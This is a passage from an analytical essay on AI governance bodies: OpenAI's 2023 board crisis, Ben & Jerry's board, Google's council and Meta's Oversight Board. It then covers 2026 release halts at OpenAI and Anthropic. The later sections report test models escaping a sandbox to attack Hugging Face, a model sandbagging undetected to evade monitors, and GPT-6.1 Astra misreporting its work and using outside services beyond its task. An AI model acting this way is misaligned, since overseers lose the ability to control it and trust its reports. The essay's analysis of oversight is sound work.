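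The testimony supports the directors' complaint about honesty, but it also shows that they had checked little. Sutskever called their process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. In his memo, he suggested several people for the directors to talk to. He had not spoken to some of them himself because it hadn't occurred to him, and he did not know of the board contacting any of them. He had fully believed Murati, and said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

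### Poor communication or too much leverage

The most common explanation for the board's defeat is that it communicated badly. Axios' *OpenAI’s saga highlights dangers of communication failures* (2023) contrasts the board's continued silence with Altman's steady contact with employees and investors. Staff complained in their letter about the lack of evidence, which supports this explanation. Lightcap and Shear both told staff that the dispute was not about safety, so employees who worried about safety had little reason to defend the directors. But the directors could not easily have published a convincing case, because much of their evidence was second-hand and came from an executive who still worked at OpenAI.

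But the two people who knew that evidence best signed the letter. Murati had supplied it, and Sutskever had put it into the memo. Murati and Altman were also texting during the crisis about how things were going, according to messages from the trial quoted in Fortune (2026). Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his shares. But he did not agree that letting OpenAI collapse at that point would serve its mission, and by Monday collapse looked likely. Since his own reasons were not enough to keep him behind the board's decision, a fuller statement would probably not have won over hundreds of colleagues who had never shared them.

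Collapse looked likely because Microsoft had made it easy for staff to leave. An employee could join Altman at the same pay, or stay at a company with few researchers left and lose the share sale. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers and held a licence to its technology, so it could have continued much of the work. The directors had legal authority over the company, but they could not match what Microsoft offered or stop staff from leaving.

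The number of signatures probably overstates how much people supported Altman. Toner later said that some employees feared retaliation, and that many believed the company would be destroyed unless he returned. In the letter, the signatories said only that they might leave, and nobody knows how many would have.

Leverage probably decided the outcome and poor communication hastened it. A detailed statement on Friday might have divided the staff and given the directors more time to negotiate. To make the firing last, they would also have needed a successor whom senior researchers accepted and some understanding with Microsoft. Arranging either would have risked alerting Altman, which Sutskever had tried to avoid by keeping the memo secret.

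The case only partly shows what would happen if a guardian halted a model. The directors removed a popular leader, which affected everyone in the company at once. If a committee delayed one release by two months, staff would keep their jobs, their chief executive and probably most of the value of their shares, so a threat to leave would be harder to organise.

### The independent board at Ben & Jerry's

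When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let an independent board protect the brand's progressive mission. Unilever filled two of the eleven seats. The other nine directors elected their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and could block a use of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations.

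The two sides kept their disputes private for about 20 years. The board says it stopped a plan in 2008 to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, by arguing that the closure would violate the mission and devastate the local economy. The arrangement therefore seems to have changed at least one expensive decision.

In July 2021 the board opposed Unilever on a much more divisive subject. The brand announced that it would not renew the licence of its Israeli manufacturer, Avi Zinger, when it expired at the end of 2022, because it did not want its ice cream sold in territories Israel captured in 1967. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", which the board had opposed and publicly disowned. Fried and Reiter explain that Israeli law prevents a company from serving Israel while refusing to serve those territories, so leaving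 the territories meant leaving Israel too.

Several American states have laws against investing in companies that boycott Israel, and their pension funds sold Unilever's securities. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts these sales at almost $1 billion and says Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and by more than a fifth over six months. But Unilever also published disappointing results that July, and in January 2022 its shares dropped after news of its failed bid for a large consumer health business. The ice cream dispute therefore caused only part of the fall, and nobody has established how large a part.

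Unilever reversed the decision in June 2022, before it could take effect. To settle a lawsuit by Zinger, it gave him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under Hebrew and Arabic names. The independent board sued. Under the merger agreement, any breach counted as irreparable damage and entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order, but in August a judge refused to issue one while the case was pending because the board had not shown such damage. The parties settled that December. Unilever promised, among other things, to give $5 million to human rights groups and to buy from Palestinian almond farmers.

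The board and Unilever were back in court by November 2024, with the board accusing Unilever of blocking some of the donations and censoring its statements about Gaza, which Unilever denied. In 2025 Unilever removed the brand's chief executive, stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation after a dispute over an audit, and moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in protest at what he saw as the loss of the brand's independence.

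Magnum then introduced a nine-year term limit for the board that also counted past service, which disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By January 2026 only the two directors appointed by the owner were left.

The former directors challenged these changes, with little success so far. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed major parts of the lawsuit in August 2026. Inklebarger's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) reports that claims about payments and governance survived. Ten days after the ruling, Mirza's *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (2026) reported that three new independent directors had joined, with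 backgrounds that included civil rights and environmental justice. In January, Magnum, the owner, had planned to choose a new independent chair, who would then select the other directors. If it followed that plan, the new directors were selected by a chair the owner chose.

The other founder, Ben Cohen, says Magnum is destroying the brand by stopping it from criticising President Trump, while Magnum says the brand is still a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum*, 2026). Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the question is whether the brand will still take stands "that not everybody agrees with". In September Magnum accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory behaviour as chair (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered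 Toxic Culture*, 2026). Whether or not it is true, the accusation fits a pattern from central banking, where Lisa Cook's opponents also moved from criticising her policies to criticising her personal conduct.

### The case for an investors' "kill switch"

People who study mission guardians usually worry that guardians will do too little, because they need investors' money and the goodwill of staff. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. They use the term "double trouble" for cases where guardians harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted. Ben & Jerry's directors tried to take the ice cream out of Israel, but a licensee whose contract was expiring became a permanent owner. OpenAI's directors tried to remove Altman, but he stayed, while they and several safety-minded researchers left.

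Fried and Reiter's remedy is the override clause in Anthropic's 2023 design. They call it a "kill switch" because stockholders could use it to dismiss the guardians. They expect the threat of dismissal to matter more than actual dismissals, much as the risk of being overruled restrains the banker in Lohmann's model. Fried told Gioino that guardians would probably back away from a plan that investors strongly disliked. Fried and Reiter don't think investors would dismiss guardians who were protecting humanity from a real danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism and government intervention. They also think the risk of a clash grows over time. The directors Unilever accepted in 2000 were quiet members of the old board, and nobody could predict what their successors would want 20 years later.

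Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a kill switch would make it harder for guardians to protect the public. Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, so he was not a complete outsider, though this does not make the argument wrong.

The main weakness of the argument is that both sets of guardians lost even though there was no kill switch. Staff and Microsoft overrode OpenAI's board in five days. Unilever gave away the Israeli rights to Ben & Jerry's, and Magnum rewrote the rules of the brand's board. Courts may still decide some of this was unlawful, but the owners had practical ways to win. The two cases therefore give little reason to think investors are defenceless, or that another way to remove guardians would have changed the result.

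A kill switch with a fixed procedure and voting threshold could still make the conflict less destructive, because investors might not need to threaten the company's collapse or spend years in court. Canada's written directive similarly provides a procedure for disputes between the government and the central bank, but it also requires the minister to act in public. A private stockholder vote would lack that safeguard unless the charter required notice and published reasons.

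Fried and Reiter's confidence in investors is also hard to accept for the cases that matter most. Investors might well support a halt if everyone agreed that a model would kill millions of people. But in a more likely dispute, the trustees see a 3% chance of disaster, the managers see almost none, and a rival is about to release its own model. Investors would bear only a small part of the harm if the trustees were right, so they would have a strong incentive to believe the managers.

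The Ben & Jerry's case may be better evidence of the problems with vague missions than of the problems with insulation. Fried and Reiter themselves argue that a boycott over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict fell outside the brand's historical mission, which focused on matters such as sustainability, charity and farming. If so, the merger agreement could have defined more strictly which subjects the board could act on, and sent disputes about its remit to an arbitrator who could rule quickly. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) similarly argues that boards and investors should define who has authority and how to escalate disputes.

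It is also uncertain whether OpenAI's directors made the world less safe. Sutskever testified that he left because he had a new vision that suited a new company. Altman might have gained more freedom from the board even if it had never challenged him. The paper covers only three companies, the third of them untested, so it cannot show how often guardians will fail. It is most useful as a warning that guardians should plan for the reaction to their decision.

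### Google's council and Meta's Oversight Board

On March 26, 2019, Google announced a much weaker body, an eight-member external council to advise it on ethical questions about AI, such as facial recognition. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google did not have to follow its advice. Google had chosen the members, who included Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove her over her views on transgender rights and immigration. One member withdrew, and on April 4 Google closed the council before it had met.

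The council could not cost Google any revenue, so commercial pressure doesn't explain its failure. It lost staff support because of its membership, before it could earn any respect through its work. Replacing James might have satisfied the petitioners but angered conservatives. The members had no terms or charter to protect them while Google looked for an answer, and Google, which had created the council, could end it with a blog post.

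Meta protected its Oversight Board much better. The board reviews Meta's decisions to leave up or remove posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In 2019 Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board, and it added $150 million in 2022. Members serve three-year terms, and the trustees can remove them for breaking a code of conduct but not for their decisions. Meta must carry out a ruling on an individual post unless doing so could break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta can reject but must respond to publicly.

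The Oversight Board's best-known case was Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook and Instagram after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In May the board upheld the suspension but criticised Meta for making it indefinite, a penalty that wasn't in the company's rules. It gave Meta six months to choose a proper penalty, and Meta set the suspension at two years. Meta followed the ruling even though it was unusually controversial and annoyed people on both sides.

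In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. They say Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. This is the board's own figure, and it counts small changes, such as a clearer notice to users, the same as expensive ones. The rate would also be higher if members avoided recommendations they expected Meta to refuse.

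Meta must follow its Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts, but it can reject the board's recommendations. In 2023 the board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

The board's power over Meta's general policies is weaker still. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the company for making the changes hastily, but it could not stop them. It also decides very few of the cases users bring to it. In 2023 it received about 400,000 appeals and issued about 50 decisions.

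Yoshino and Lemos recommend a similar body for AI companies, with irrevocable funding, staggered terms, removal only for cause and published decisions. They criticise Anthropic for giving its trustees one-year terms and letting shareholders override them. Fried and Reiter want the opposite on this point. Yoshino and Lemos have an interest in presenting their own board as a model, though they call it "far from perfect".

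The record of Meta's Oversight Board is encouraging for small decisions, but Meta loses hardly any money when it restores or deletes one post, and it can comply without changing how it makes money. A ruling against its advertising system or a major product would be more comparable to halting an AI model, but Meta never gave the board the power to make such a ruling.

### Powers, allies and reasons

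| | OpenAI's board in 2023 | Ben & Jerry's board | Google's council | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Full control of the company | Veto over uses of the brand, shared duty for the social mission | Advice only | Binding rulings on posts, advice on policy |
| Main allies | Hardly any after staff turned against it | The founders and political activists | None with power over Google | Trustees who hold its money |
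| Reasons given | One sentence | A short public statement, altered by the owner's appointee | None, because it never made a decision | A full written opinion in standard cases |
| Duration | Firing reversed within five days | Decision reversed after 11 months, original board gone after 25 years | Closed after nine days | Still working after six years |

Formal power did not determine how long a body's decisions lasted. OpenAI's directors had the most formal power, yet their decision was reversed the fastest. The Oversight Board has much less, but Meta agreed to each of its powers in advance and can tolerate the results.

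Written reasons don't fully explain the difference either. Ben & Jerry's directors clearly told the public why they objected to the sales, but this probably strengthened the opposition, because many people disagreed with the aim itself. The Oversight Board's opinions also help Meta, which can refer angry users to them.

The legal system might have protected both OpenAI's directors and Ben & Jerry's board, but it worked too slowly. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had authority over OpenAI's non-profit in 2023, but they had no visible influence during the five days in which the board lost. Two years later, they made the non-profit keep control of the company. Ben & Jerry's board went to court only after Unilever had transferred the Israeli rights. A charter would protect a guardian better if it barred any changes for a few weeks while a court or an official considered the dispute.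 That would work when a guardian has halted a model, because the model can stay unreleased in the meantime, but a court cannot order 700 employees to keep working.

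## AI models held back by company management

A guardian that orders a halt to a model depends on managers to carry it out. That dependence doesn't arise when managers order the halt themselves, as OpenAI's did twice in 2026. In August they disclosed that they had paused training on some of their newest models, and in September they cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which they had planned to launch within weeks. Anthropic's managers limited the release of their Mythos model, but they had dropped a promise to stop if their safeguards were inadequate.

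### OpenAI slows down in August

In July, models that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox, a closed computing environment, and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for doing tasks well.

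Tests then raised a separate concern about Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" capabilities. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On August 18, it added in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold.

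*OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) called the halt "indefinite" and quoted Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". But smaller training runs continued, and the large one restarted on August 28. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also said it would eventually release Astra.

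It is not clear who made the decision. OpenAI's posts attribute it only to "we" and do not mention the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which may have demanded the pause, approved it or simply heard about it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the framework required the company to slow down until it had the right safeguards. Sam Altman defended the pause in public, and OpenAI told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

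The company explained its reasons in much more detail than OpenAI's directors did when they fired Altman in 2023. It admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools, and said the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone now uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This gives staff a limited power to halt work without waiting for a committee.

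Staff pressure seems to have favoured caution this time. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that without a pause, more researchers would have left. Several senior safety staff had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had fired Altman, called the pause a positive sign.

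Investors also had reason to accept it. OpenAI was preparing for an expected stock-market listing, and another break-in could have hurt them more than a delay of a few weeks would. The company had no public share price from which to judge their reaction.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1, but judged its new safeguards good enough for release. Two days later it released the model to selected organisations, with paying customers to follow within days (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The company had not announced a release date before the pause, so outsiders can't tell how much the pause delayed the launch or reduced revenue.

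The new model, Astra, behaved better in OpenAI's tests. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was also harder to monitor. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI still decided that Astra was safe enough to release, which may have been right, but it was judging the model against a standard it had set itself.

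### The release OpenAI cancelled

The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed this to Reuters (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The model could handle harder tasks with less human help, but in testing it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its work inaccurately. It also used outside services in ways that went beyond its task, without asking permission (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

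Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the model had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation or on telling users what it had done. Neither Stanciuc nor Gangwar mentions a role for the SSC. Paul Christiano had joined the committee earlier that month, but the timing alone is not evidence that he influenced the decision.

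Outside experts welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but disliked having to rely on the company's goodwill. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), Fazl Barez of Oxford University called for independent oversight and a way to find out how such decisions are made. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to lead on enforceable rules, and complained that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

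The decision may also have been good business, as Baronchelli's comparison suggests. Customers give these models access to their files and accounts, so a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a faulty product as well as a safety risk. OpenAI could wait more easily because it had released GPT-6 Astra and two other models that month. But it gave up a new flagship model just before its annual developer conference, where it could have announced the release.

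OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If that model replaced the cancelled one, customers waited about two to six weeks longer than planned. Such a delay matters in a fast-moving market, but much less than an order to shelve a model for a year would.

### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which had strong cyber capabilities, and in June released what Axios describes as a safer version. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares the restricted release of Mythos with OpenAI's later decision to give some organisations access to Astra first.

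Anthropic's trustees reportedly encouraged the limited release. If they did, managers were free to reject the advice. Crediting the trustees with the result would require knowing what managers had planned before the trustees spoke.

Managers had their own reasons for restricting access. A limited release makes it harder for criminals to get the model, lets selected customers use it to find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers do, and can bring in some revenue. A guardian in the earlier economic example would propose this kind of compromise if the owners were likely to overrule a complete ban. Managers who were cautious from the start could also have chosen the same release.

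### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more powerful. In 2023, Anthropic pledged in the policy not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it largely removed that pledge in February 2026. In the revised policy, it argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

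This argument is strongest if the company that pauses is more careful than its rivals and those rivals use the pause to overtake it. If Anthropic's managers no longer intended to keep the pledge, removing it was also more candid than leaving it in the policy, where it would have misled people who relied on it.

But a promise to stop is most useful when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, which is usually when rivals are close. Anthropic kept its pledge for more than two years and dropped it as competition intensified, much as the government in the flood-plain example builds levees once people have built houses there. The critic writing for Just Security accuses the company of having "quietly gutted" its central safeguard, and sees the change as typical of companies that enforce their own rules only when it suits them. This criticism doesn't answer Anthropic's point about competition,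 but it explains why outsiders should be wary of safety policies that a company can rewrite alone. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that had required its August slowdown.

OpenAI's August pause also tested Anthropic's assumption that its rivals would keep going. Four days before OpenAI disclosed the full extent of the pause, Anthropic had said in a 186-page report that it did not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. OpenAI slowed down without waiting for Anthropic, which weakens the most pessimistic version of the argument. But a partial pause of a few weeks costs a company much less than the open-ended halt that Anthropic's old pledge could have required. Anthropic could also reply that OpenAI had more to fix. According to Axios, Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, but only after they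 were accidentally given internet access.

Anthropic still prefers collective restraint. In June it called for a global pause in AI development, and it has signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" with other frontier companies. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus as a commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but to accept the other measures only if the whole industry does. By his account, Anthropic also tells investors in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. A trustee who wanted the company to stop alone would therefore oppose a central part of the business plan.

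The trust could not have blocked the February revision through the board, because its appointees did not become a majority until April. The trustees may have objected to the revision, or they may have agreed that pausing alone would do more harm than good. If Mowshowitz is right about the prospectus, Anthropic was still unwilling to slow down alone six months after the trust's appointees became a majority, so by then the trustees had either accepted that position or failed to change it.

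### Would a guardian have made a difference?

Managers who halt work can change their minds and resume it without overriding anyone. OpenAI restarted its large training run when it decided that its new safeguards were ready, and no rule required an outsider to agree. These halts show that management can stop some work for a while, but not that an order to stop would last if management opposed it.

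Managers also found these halts worth their cost. Unlike the owners in the earlier economic example, OpenAI would itself have borne much of the harm from another break-in or from an agent deceiving its customers. A warning about a model's dangerous abilities can even help sell it. Two days after OpenAI rated Astra critical, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" at the end of a briefing on the model.

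The decisions could still be sincere, since managers can care about safety while protecting the business, and the costs they accepted were real. A sceptic who dismisses every halt that might have helped the company could not recognise a good one. But the hardest case for a guardian is a model that managers consider safe and profitable and the guardian considers too dangerous, and no public account describes any of these decisions as such a case.

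The SSC may still have influenced the decision without giving an order. If OpenAI's managers expected the committee to reject GPT-6.1 Astra, they could have cancelled the model themselves to avoid a formal conflict. The public announcement would have been the same as if the committee had never reviewed the model.

The committee's confidentiality makes it hard to tell whether anything like this happened. In November 2025 its chair, Zico Kolter, would not say whether it had ever halted a release, according to Fortune (2025). In May 2026, before either of the decisions described here, he testified in court about two formal requests for delay.

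Better evidence would come from what managers planned before the committee saw the test results. OpenAI could record management's proposed release date and safeguards before each review, then publish them a year or two later beside the final decision. If the committee often changed the plan, readers would see its influence even where it had never issued an order. Managers who expected publication might write more cautious proposals to look responsible, as newer Fed officials spoke differently once they knew the transcripts would be published. The record would still be more informative than an announcement written after everyone had agreed.
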